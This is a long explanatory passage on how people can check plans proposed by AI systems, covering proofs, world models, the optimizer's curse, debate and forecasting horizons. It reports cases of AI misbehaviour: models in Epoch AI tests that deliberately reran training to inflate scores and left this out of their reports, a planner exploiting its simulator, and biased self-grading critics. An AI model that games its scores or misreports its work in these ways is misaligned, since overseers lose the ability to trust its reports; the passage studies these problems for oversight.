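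In November METR compared checkable tasks with ones that are hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities models need for AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. It originally found that the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one such task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical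 arguments.

Designing a useful test is similar to writing a specification, because both involve deciding what matters and defining it so that others can measure it. METR's result therefore suggests that models may be much better at proving that a program meets a specification than at choosing the specification. This is weak evidence, because the result covers only one kind of task.

### Patches that cause new failures

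A patch for a security flaw is a small plan with an unusually clear goal, which is to stop a known attack from working. Anyone can check this by trying the attack again. But the patch can still harm the system around it. Suppose attackers trigger a flaw in a program by sending very long messages, and a patch makes the program reject any message of more than 255 characters. This stops the attack, but it also breaks an old payroll system that sends the program 300 characters every Friday. Nobody had written into a specification that the program must accept the payroll system's messages, because accepting them had never been a problem before.

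A series of outages in mid-November 2026 drew attention to this risk. AI tools had been finding security flaws quickly, and organisations were rushing to patch them. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write for the Associated Press that the rush to patch can itself cause glitches. When a classified network at the US National Security Agency went down, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the patching of flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use, and said that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards. Microsoft traced part of its own outage that week to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, months before the outage.

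The evidence that AI-found flaws led to the outages is strongest for the NSA. An official said they had, but the agency itself mentioned only routine maintenance. Microsoft said that AI hadn't caused its outage, and didn't explain what its network fix was for. The government and the companies found no sign of an attack or of a link between the outages. Still, the people who check patches are under pressure. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Experts told the newspaper that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems.

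### If proofs become cheap

Suppose an AI could, for a few pounds, prove any provable statement about a program. A computer would check the proof, and people would only have to decide whether the statement was the one they needed proved.

For some requirements this would solve most of the problem. "The program never reads or writes outside its own memory" means nearly the same thing for every program, so experts can write the specification once and everybody can reuse it. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it dealt with each year were memory errors. Proofs could rule out most of these errors without anyone reading the code. For a patch, a reviewer could ask for a proof that the program behaves exactly as before on every input that doesn't trigger the flaw. The patch that broke the payroll system would fail this test, because some harmless messages also have more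 than 255 characters. The proof wouldn't show whether the computer restarts properly after the update, unless someone thought to include that requirement too.

For most other requirements, if proofs became easy to produce, the hard part would be writing the specification. That is often an improvement. Klein and colleagues note that seL4's abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are in the same notation, and it uses simpler ideas. People can also test a specification by working out what it requires in familiar cases, or by writing deliberately bad programs, such as the sorter that returns an empty list, and checking whether the specification excludes them. AI can help with this as well. But if one AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof, it may build the same misunderstanding into all three, and the proof checker would not detect it. The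 papers in which OpenAI's Lean code proved something other than the main theorem show that such mismatches happen even in mathematics, where the intended statement is already in print.

The specification for the floodgate controller also has to mention things outside the computer. Its main requirement is that the water never rise above the top of the wall, and no program can guarantee this in every flood. A proof might show that the water stays below the top if no more than 3,000 cubic metres flow in per second, the gates open within ten minutes, and the sensors are accurate to five centimetres. A computer can check this proof, but the officials need records of the river, and somebody who understands them, to find out whether a storm could bring 4,000 cubic metres per second.

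## How much the checker must know about the world

The officials need to know something about rain and rivers in this valley to find out whether a storm could overwhelm the floodgates. The planner may know far more about both. A world model is any representation, in a mind or a program, that predicts the results of an action. If judging a plan takes a world model as good as the planner's, people can't judge the plans of an AI that understands the world better than they do.

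### Following one plan

Suppose the water level in the reservoir is always in one of 100 bands, and each month the operators choose one of ten gate openings. Next month's band depends partly on the rain, so each combination of a band and an opening has its own list of probabilities for next month's band. A planner looking for the best rule may need all 1,000 lists. A rule assigns one opening to each band, so a checker who wants to know what it will do needs only the 100 lists for those openings. If the water never reaches the top 30 bands under this rule, 70 lists are enough.

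How much this saves depends on the requirement. Checking whether the rule keeps the town dry in 99 years out of 100 involves only that rule. To check whether it is the best rule, the checker needs the other 900 lists as well, and to check whether the dam is better than no dam, the checker also needs a model of the river without one.

The checker needs fewer facts, but they may be harder to learn. If operators have always opened the gates a quarter of the way in band 60, decades of records show what happens next. A new rule that opens them fully in band 60 relies on a list that nobody has records for. A planner that finds new plans will often rely on such lists, so the 100 lists the checker needs may be the ones people know least about.

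### Being right about what affects the verdict

The checker's lists don't have to be correct in every detail. Suppose that fully opening the gates sends the surplus water down the east channel with probability 0.5, down the west channel with probability 0.3, and into the town with probability 0.2. A checker whose model has probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 is badly wrong about the channels, but can still give the right answer if the officials only ask how likely the town is to flood.

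Christopher Grimm and colleagues named this idea value equivalence in 2020. If we ignore any gains and losses along the way, two models are value equivalent when, for every action the plan takes, the sum of p(s′) × v(s′) over all possible next states s′ is the same in both. The term p(s′) is the probability of reaching s′, and v(s′) is a number for how good s′ is. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly holds that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

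Value equivalence is always relative to particular plans and particular values. If someone starts a fish farm on the west channel, v changes, and the model that was good enough for the town overstates the danger to the fish by more than a factor of two. For a plan with open-ended consequences, nobody has a complete v, so nobody can tell which of the model's errors are harmless.

Unfamiliar plans can also be harder to check. DeepMind's program MuZero learned chess and Go using a model trained to predict only what mattered for choosing moves. In 2023, Jinke He and colleagues found that the predictions of such models became less accurate for ways of playing that differed from those in training. A checker whose model works well for ordinary river plans could likewise be less accurate for an unusual one.

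### Facts that the checker lacks

A missing fact can make a checker reject a good plan. Suppose the planner knows that warm nights in March melt the snow on a northern ridge and send a surge of water into the reservoir three days later. The planner's rule empties a third of the reservoir in early March, which looks wasteful to a checker who doesn't know about the surge. Rejecting the plan wastes some water or electricity, and the planner has a reason to explain the surge to the checker.

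A checker can also accept a harmful plan because it lacks a fact that counts against the plan. This is more dangerous, because the plan looks fine and nobody has a reason to question it. A planner that searches for plans the checker will rate highly will tend to find such plans, even if it isn't trying to deceive.

### The best-looking of many plans

Even random errors mislead a checker who sees only the plan that scored highest. Suppose a planner compares many equally good plans, gives each a score that is as likely to be too high as too low, and submits the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the error in one score) if there were 10 plans, 2.5 if there were 100 and 3.2 if there were 1,000. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If 1,000 dam designs would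 each exactly break even, and the standard error is £200 million, the highest-scoring design will appear to make a profit of about £650 million on average.

The curse is weaker when some plans really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option | Average overrating of the chosen option, in standard errors |
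|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Their original paper understated the overrating at a gap of 1, giving it as 0.22, because of a mistake in the simulation. A reader at a consulting firm told them about the mistake after the paper was published.

The usual remedy is to move each score towards what the checker would have expected before seeing it. If the true benefits of dam designs vary as much as the errors do, and the average design breaks even, then on average half of a high score is error. The checker should treat a score of £700 million as £350 million, however many designs the planner compared. But it isn't obvious what starting expectation to use, as one commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected. For dams, the checker could use the record of earlier dams, but a plan unlike any before it has no such record.

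If all the scores are equally noisy, this correction doesn't change which plan comes first. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that someone who only wants the best option can do well by taking the highest score, even though that score is too high. The correction matters more to an approving body, which has to decide whether the winner is good enough to carry out. It can also change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Another commenter on the same post imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine labels may be off by as much as 19, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so anyone who chooses the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 holds.

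The curse also affects a competition between planners. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) considers ten bidders for an item that goes to the bidder with the highest estimate. A bidder whose estimate is perfect wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 contests. Similarly, if ten planners submit equally good plans and officials choose the one with the best forecast, an honest and accurate planner will hardly ever win.

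A more powerful search for plans doesn't correct errors in how the model scores them. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives a bound. Suppose the model's score for every possible plan is within ε of the plan's true value, and the search finds a plan whose score is within δ of the highest. The chosen plan is then at most 2ε + δ worse than the best one, because the model may overrate the chosen plan by ε and underrate the best plan by ε. A better search reduces δ but not ε. Because ε has to cover every plan, including kinds nobody has tried, a good average record on past plans doesn't establish it.

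### Using a different model

So far the planner and the checker have used the same scores. Suppose instead that the checker has a separate model whose errors are unrelated to the planner's. The planner chose its plan partly because its own model overrated it, but the checker's score for that plan will still be right on average, even if its model is much rougher. So a checker may manage with a worse world model than the planner's if the two models' errors are unrelated.

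This works only if the planner can't use the checker's model to search for plans that pass. Suppose a useless plan has a 5% chance of passing the check. A planner that submits ten different useless plans has a 40% chance of getting at least one approved, and one that submits fifty has a 92% chance. An approving body can limit the number of submissions and keep its model private.

Making the errors unrelated is much harder. Both models probably learned from the same river records and textbooks, and if neither model includes the effect of silt on the delta, comparing them will not show that effect.

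### Plans that exploit a model's errors

The optimizer's curse grows slowly when errors are random. Even with a million equally good plans, the highest score is only about 4.9 standard errors too high. But a learned model can also have large, systematic errors in situations it has rarely encountered, and a planner may choose plans that lead to those situations and remain in them.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, have seen this often. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a model to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs that the player must dodge. They then trained a player entirely inside the model, and it learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from ever completing a shot. In one version the player survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer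 than a player making random moves. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model more random, the player could no longer rely on the model's faults, and it averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

The player exploited the model without any intent to deceive, because training rewarded survival in the model and this was the easiest way to survive there. A large difference between the player's scores in the model and in the real game is a clear sign of exploitation, but Ha and Schmidhuber could see that difference only because they had the real game.

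A planner can exploit a model of people's approval in the same way. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI let one AI model stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's approval. As they optimised harder, the smaller model's ratings kept rising, but the first model's ratings rose and then fell, meaning that the answers had started to get worse.

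*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes how a formal check could pass an unsafe plan for the same reason. A robot delivers packages in a warehouse and has learned about the building mostly from its main corridor. It finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its world model predicts no collisions there, so it can be proved within the model that the robot avoids collisions. But forklifts use the shortcut, and the robot has never seen them. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark routes with too little data as uncertified. One method he discusses keeps every model that fits the data and accepts a new plan only if it is an improvement in all of them. Some of those models would include forklifts in the shortcut, so the robot would have to stay in the corridor until somebody had collected more data. This method protects people but rejects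 some good plans, and it still depends on one of the models being correct.

### Getting the model out of the planner

If the planner's world model is better than the checker's, the checker might try to obtain it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, the checker can do this just by watching the planner's choices.

Their theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and then chooses actions in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. The probabilities of moving between states stay fixed, and every state can be reached from every other. The goals consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From such an agent's choices one can then work out the probability P of any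 step in the world, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to give the agent goals with two incompatible ways to succeed and see which one it chooses. Suppose we want to know how often opening a gate by one notch lowers the water to the next band. We ask the agent to open the gate 100 times and let it choose between getting that result more than 20 times and getting it at most 20 times. If it chooses "more than 20", we raise the number until it switches. If it switches at about 30, the probability is about 0.3. An agent that often chose the less likely option would fail too often to satisfy the theorem's condition, so its choices have to reflect the true probability.

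If δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals, the extracted model's error for a step with a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.11. For a step with a probability of 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the model might omit the step. Richens and colleagues note that agents don't have to learn such rare steps unless they succeed more reliably or at longer tasks. The collapse of a dam is likely to be one of these rare steps.

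They tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to pursue longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that the agent can't fully observe and to agents that can pursue fewer kinds of goals.

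A checker could use an extracted model to simulate the plan or try other plans. It could also compare the model with the planner's written forecasts. If the planner's choices imply that the delta will lose its silt, but the planner predicts the opposite in its report, something is wrong with either the choices or the report. Richens and colleagues suggest the result may answer the worry that capable agents will outpace people's ability to model the world, because the extracted model gets more accurate as the agent gets more capable.

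But several conditions limit its use for the dam. The checker has to know that the planner succeeds at long sequences of goals in this world, and for rivers and governments that evidence takes decades to collect. The planner also has to try its best at every question, because one that deliberately chose badly could give the checker a false model. The method yields a separate probability for each step between states, and the valley has far too many possible states to list, so the checker would have to decide which parts to ask about. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step. So an AI that knows a lot about rivers but plans only one move ahead might reveal none of that knowledge this way.

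### Asking for explanations

The more ordinary way to use a planner's knowledge is to ask for its reasons, so that other people can test what only the planner knew. The planner that wants to empty a third of the reservoir in March can tell the checker about the snow. A hydrologist can then check the records to see whether a surge came three days after the warm nights.

Many explanations can't be tested so directly, and a planner may learn to give the ones that people find convincing. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose developers train an AI to answer questions about a plan's effects, using cases where inspectors know the right answers. The AI could learn to report what it predicts, or it could learn to report what an inspector would conclude. Both approaches give the right answers in training and differ only in cases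 where the inspectors would be wrong, which are the cases where the officials need help.

An AI's explanations of its work can be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI gave the models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to invent a better training technique. Both struggled, and then reran nearly identical training runs until chance made the results look better. The models' notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores, so they were using the optimizer's curse deliberately. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The reports weren't directly untrue, but a reader would have believed that the methods worked.

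An honest mistake can look just as convincing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), another Epoch study, describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

### Independent critics

People caught these faults by examining the work closely, and other AI systems might catch them with less effort. For example, an AI critic might show that the flood calculation uses rainfall from the wrong decade, and the checker can easily confirm that.

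AI critics have become good at this kind of work, at least in some settings. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. Former journal editors and an AI judge, who didn't know which reviews were which, both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The editors' preference is stronger evidence, since an AI judge may favor the way AI systems write. But readers can prefer a review even when it misses a paper's most important flaw.

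AI systems make worse critics when they compare their own work with someone else's. *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* finds that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves to résumés by people or other models, even when the content is equally good. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more biased. Part of the measured bias may be error, because a judge that can't solve a problem will sometimes prefer a wrong answer whoever wrote it, but that is equally bad for someone relying on the verdict.

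This bias does the most harm where people still do better work than models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If an approving body asks a model to choose between the model's own river plan and a better one by a hydrologist, the body could end up with the worse plan.

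Rewarding a model according to its own grades makes those grades less reliable. Africa and Ting tried this with two small models in *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?* The grades rose substantially, but the accuracy of the answers didn't rise to match. Developers who want useful critics should therefore reward them for finding flaws that someone else has confirmed.

Adding more judges helps only if their errors differ. According to Arbuzov, if k judges have biases with correlation ρ, averaging them removes as much bias as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges would. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging also reduces their random error to 0.29 of one judge's, so their verdict becomes much more consistent but hardly less biased. Language models that learned from similar text may have biases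 this correlated, and twelve copies of one model almost certainly do.

### Debate

A critic's objection may be wrong or misleading, so it helps the checker to hear the planner's reply and the critic's answer to it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed turning this exchange into a contest in which two AI systems take turns arguing for opposite answers to a question. A less capable judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system.

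In theory, a debate can settle far harder questions than a certificate can. Take the plan "add one until every digit is 1" for a counter with 50 binary digits, which runs for about 10^15 steps. Alice claims that the counter ends in a certain state, and Bob denies it. The judge could never follow all the steps, but they can proceed as follows:

1. Alice states what the counter shows halfway through.
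2. Bob chooses the half that he thinks she has described wrongly, and they forget about the other half.
3. They repeat this with the remaining half, then with half of that, and so on.
4. After about 50 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

If Alice's original claim is true and she answers truthfully, every later claim is also true, and she wins whatever Bob chooses. If her original claim is false, at least one half contains an error whatever she says about the midpoint, and Bob can keep choosing a faulty half until the judge sees a false step. The same procedure works for any computation that uses a modest amount of memory, so a debate with a fast judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class that includes evaluating plans with loops.

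The argument assumes that Bob knows which half is wrong, which may require him to do the entire computation himself. It also assumes that the two debaters don't cooperate and that the judge can check the last step without error. Checking that step is easy for a counter, because everyone knows the rule for adding one. But if the last step is "with this much rain in May, the sandbank will hold", the judge still needs to know about the river. Debate can reduce what the judge has to know to one small fact, but it can't supply a fact that neither the debaters nor the judge knows.

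Experiments with human debaters revealed another problem. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build a long argument in which every step looked plausible, and that the honest debater, despite knowing the conclusion was false, couldn't find the faulty step. Bob is then in the position of the mathematicians who read Kempe's proof. In later theoretical work, Irving and others designed debates in which the honest side needs much less computation, but these designs require additional assumptions about the arguments, such as that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in many uncertain steps.

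Experiments with debate have given mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people and weaker AI models to answer questions about stories they couldn't read, after a debate between stronger models that could. People were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and the weaker models' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed each quotation was real. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the judge had as much information as the debaters and was only less able, it sometimes did no better with debate than when answering alone.

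Both results suggest that debate is best at bringing out evidence that the judge can confirm. A debate about the dam could do this well for anything in the river's records, because the judge can check whether a quotation is accurate. The judge can't check claims about sediment levels in 2060 this way, because those levels haven't been recorded yet.

### Agreement from a shared error

When five AI critics find nothing wrong with a plan, either the plan is sound or the critics have the same blind spot. The officials can test for a shared blind spot by hiding known flaws in copies of the plan. Suppose they plant ten, and each critic finds eight. If the critics' mistakes were independent, the chance that all five would miss a given flaw would be 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five miss the same two, they probably share a blind spot, and their agreement about the rest of the plan is little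 better evidence than one critic's opinion. But the officials can plant only the kinds of flaws they know about, so a good result doesn't rule out a blind spot that they share with the critics.

Debate between critics can also fail to help the judge. Suppose one critic argues that the dam will deprive the delta of silt, and another replies that erosion below the dam will replace it. Each answers every objection, and the judge agrees with whoever spoke last. Repeating the debate with the critics' sides swapped can show whether the judge is responding to the argument or to the speaker. If the better speaker wins both times, the judge has learned little about how the dam would affect the delta.

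At that point the judge can ask both critics to name a measurement for which they predict different results. If they disagree about how much silt will pass a certain bridge next spring, someone can measure it. If their predictions differ only after 2050, no measurement in the next few years will settle the dispute.

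## Deciding how far ahead consequences can be predicted

Astronomers can predict the eclipses of 2050 to the minute, but nobody can say whether clouds will hide them. The effects of a plan also differ in how far ahead they can be predicted. For each effect that matters, a checker needs to find the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead forecasts stay better than a base-rate guess. A base-rate guess uses only how often something has happened before, or how large it usually is.

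### Comparing old forecasts with a base rate

The most direct method is to collect old forecasts of the same quantity and sort them by how far ahead people made them. Suppose that always guessing the river's average June flow gives a typical error of 200 cubic metres per second. If forecasts made three days ahead were typically wrong by 60, ten days ahead by 170 and twenty days ahead by 200, then the horizon, where forecasts stop being better than that guess, lies between ten and twenty days.

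*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports how well AI models forecast events at different ranges in a simulated world. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Nine models averaged 0.205 on questions about events 30 turns ahead, but 0.287 at the worst range and 0.264 at 210 turns, both worse than answering 50% every time. They scored below 0.032 on questions about the present, so they had understood the reports they were given.

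If there are no old forecasts, the checker can run a trusted model twice from slightly different starting states and see how long the two runs stay similar. That time is an upper limit on the horizon, because faults in the model also make real forecasts less accurate. If there is no trusted model either, the horizon is unknown, and the checker shouldn't assume it is long.

### Small errors that grow

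In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows exponentially. An initial error e becomes about e × exp(λt) after time t, where λ is a growth rate called the Lyapunov exponent. Setting this equal to the largest error the checker can tolerate gives

horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error).

If errors double every 1.5 days, λ is ln(2)/1.5, or about 0.46 per day. A checker who can tolerate 100-fold growth in the error gets a horizon of ln(100)/0.46, or about 10 days. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely allows 1,000-fold growth but adds only 5 days. Reaching 30 days would take measurements 10,000 times more precise than the original ones.

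The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this behaviour in 1961, when he restarted a computer weather simulation from the middle. He typed in numbers from a printout, which showed 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run matched the old one at first, but the differences doubled about every four days, and by the second month the two runs no longer resembled each other. At that rate, after 44 days an error of 0.000127 grows to 0.26, about half the size of the original number.

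In 1969 Lorenz suggested that the atmosphere might be harder to predict than the formula implies, because errors in small patterns such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from medium-sized weather patterns to large ones, 3 days to reach the medium-sized ones from the next size down, and 1.8 days for the step before that, with each step taking 60% as long as the one after it. However small the pattern where the error starts, it would reach the large patterns within 12.5 days, so better measurements could not extend forecasts of those patterns beyond that. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

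The usual limit for forecasting a particular day's weather is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. It also cites a 2019 estimate that starting data ten times better than today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

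### What AI weather models show about the two-week limit

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather, and they now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. Vonich and Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to test the two-week limit. They started from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a given day in 2020, ran the model, compared the result with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the error at ten days was 86% lower on average. With a longer version of the procedure, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard. (By this standard, a forecast's departures from the seasonal average must have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones.)

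Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Part of the adjustment also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting states into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Still, the starting state contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather it had to reproduce, so the procedure couldn't have just stored the answer there. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the atmosphere's large patterns may be predictable for a month, and that small-scale errors may affect these patterns only weakly.

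In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the lack of a butterfly effect in AI weather models to training data that leaves out small and fast changes. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps showed no butterfly effect and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed something like the effect, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The 24-hour version seems to have learned the average influence of small patterns without the errors that come with them.

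This makes AI models good at forecasting but unreliable for measuring the horizon. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that errors in the large-scale variables grew about eight times more slowly in an AI model trained on coarse data than in the system itself. A checker who used that model's λ in the formula would get a horizon about eight times too long. Comparing old forecasts with what really happened avoids this mistake. By that test, forecasts made in advance still fail within about two weeks.

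Past the horizon, the base rate is often still useful. Hydrologists can estimate how often a March storm will bring more water than the dam's gates can release, even though nobody can forecast the rain on 3 March 2040. If the chance of a dangerous flood is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. This assumes the yearly chance stays the same, which it won't if the climate warms or somebody clears the forest upstream.

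### Forecasts that change what people do

People may change their behaviour in response to a forecast or a plan, whereas a storm is unaffected by its forecast. Systems that respond in this way are called reflexive. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this response undermines a common way of choosing economic policy. Past records showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so it seemed that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation. Suppose people expect 2% inflation, and each percentage point of inflation above what they expect lowers unemployment by half a point. Raising inflation to 6% then lowers unemployment by two points at first. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to its original level, but inflation is still 6%.

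The Lucas critique is that a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another. Records from before the dam may show that a flood of a certain height destroys 50 houses. Once the dam is built, people may feel safe enough to build a thousand more houses on the flood plain, and a flood of the same height would then destroy many more than 50. The checker can ask, for each relationship in the plan's model, whether the plan would give people a reason to behave differently.

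Sometimes forecasters can keep updating a forecast until it agrees with the behaviour it causes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies when this works. Suppose that each spring the dam's operators publish a forecast of how much water farmers will use that summer. A high forecast makes farmers expect a shortage, so they plant crops that need less water. The operators forecast 700 million litres a day in the first year, and each year after that they use the previous summer's demand as the new forecast.

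| Year | Demand if farmers respond weakly (900 − 0.5 × forecast) | Demand if farmers respond strongly (1,320 − 1.2 × forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 480 |
| 2 | 625 | 744 |
| 3 | 588 | 427 |
| 4 | 606 | 807 |
| 5 | 597 | 351 |

A forecast of 600 would come true in both cases. The operators' forecasts get closer to 600 every year if the response is weak, but if it is strong they move further away unless the first forecast is exactly 600.

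*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the general condition, which is that repeated updating settles on a single forecast if ε is less than γ/β. Here ε is how much the outcomes shift when the forecast changes by one unit, γ is how sharply the forecaster's loss curves around its lowest point, and β is how sensitive the slope of the loss is to changes in the forecast or the outcome. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so the farmers' response has to be smaller than the change in the forecast. A response of 0.5 meets this condition, but 1.2 doesn't. If the condition fails, updating may still settle, but this isn't guaranteed.

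A forecast that has stopped changing can still be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a stable forecast is close to the best one available, taking into account how people react to each forecast. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some cases the only stable forecast is the worst one. It fits the behaviour it causes as well as possible, but any other forecast would have caused behaviour that led to smaller losses. So if a planner reports that its forecast has stopped changing, the checker still has to ask what other forecasts would have led to.

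### Opponents and organisms that adapt

An adaptive system responds to a plan even if nobody in it knows about the plan. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to reduce the number of wild rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had largely replaced the original, because rabbits infected with them lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to spread the virus. The rabbits also evolved resistance. Frank Fenner's team infected wild rabbits from Lake Urana in New South Wales with a standard strain, and the share that died fell from about 90% to about 25% in seven years.

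A forecast based on the virus's first summers would have been very wrong by 1960. Biologists could have foreseen that resistance would appear, but its timing and strength would have been much harder to predict. In adaptive systems, the prediction horizon depends on how quickly the other side can change. Rabbits need several generations to develop resistance, but traders can copy or exploit a new strategy within days. An intelligent opponent can also search for a plan's weakest point, as the program that beat KataGo did.

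### How accuracy falls in forecasting tournaments

Nobody has a formula for politics and economics like the one for chaotic systems, but there are records of people's forecasts. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, employs "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) reports that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an outcome than ordinary users of the company's public website were 30 days before. Better forecasters can therefore predict many times further ahead, at least on questions like these.

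Forecasts generally become more accurate as an event gets closer. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) finds this both for AI models and for prediction markets, where people bet on events. But measuring the effect requires comparing forecasts made at different times on the same question. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* used data from two forecasting websites and found that forecasts on the same question were less accurate when made further ahead, but found no clear drop in accuracy between short-range questions and different, long-range ones. One likely reason is that people ask easier questions about the distant future, such as whether Norway will have nuclear weapons in 25 years.

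Very few studies of forecasting cover more than ten years. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder, reviewed long-range forecasting and found only a few systematic studies, all with serious limitations. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) published a more recent study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders.

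They measured accuracy by the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, report these scores:

| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
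| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

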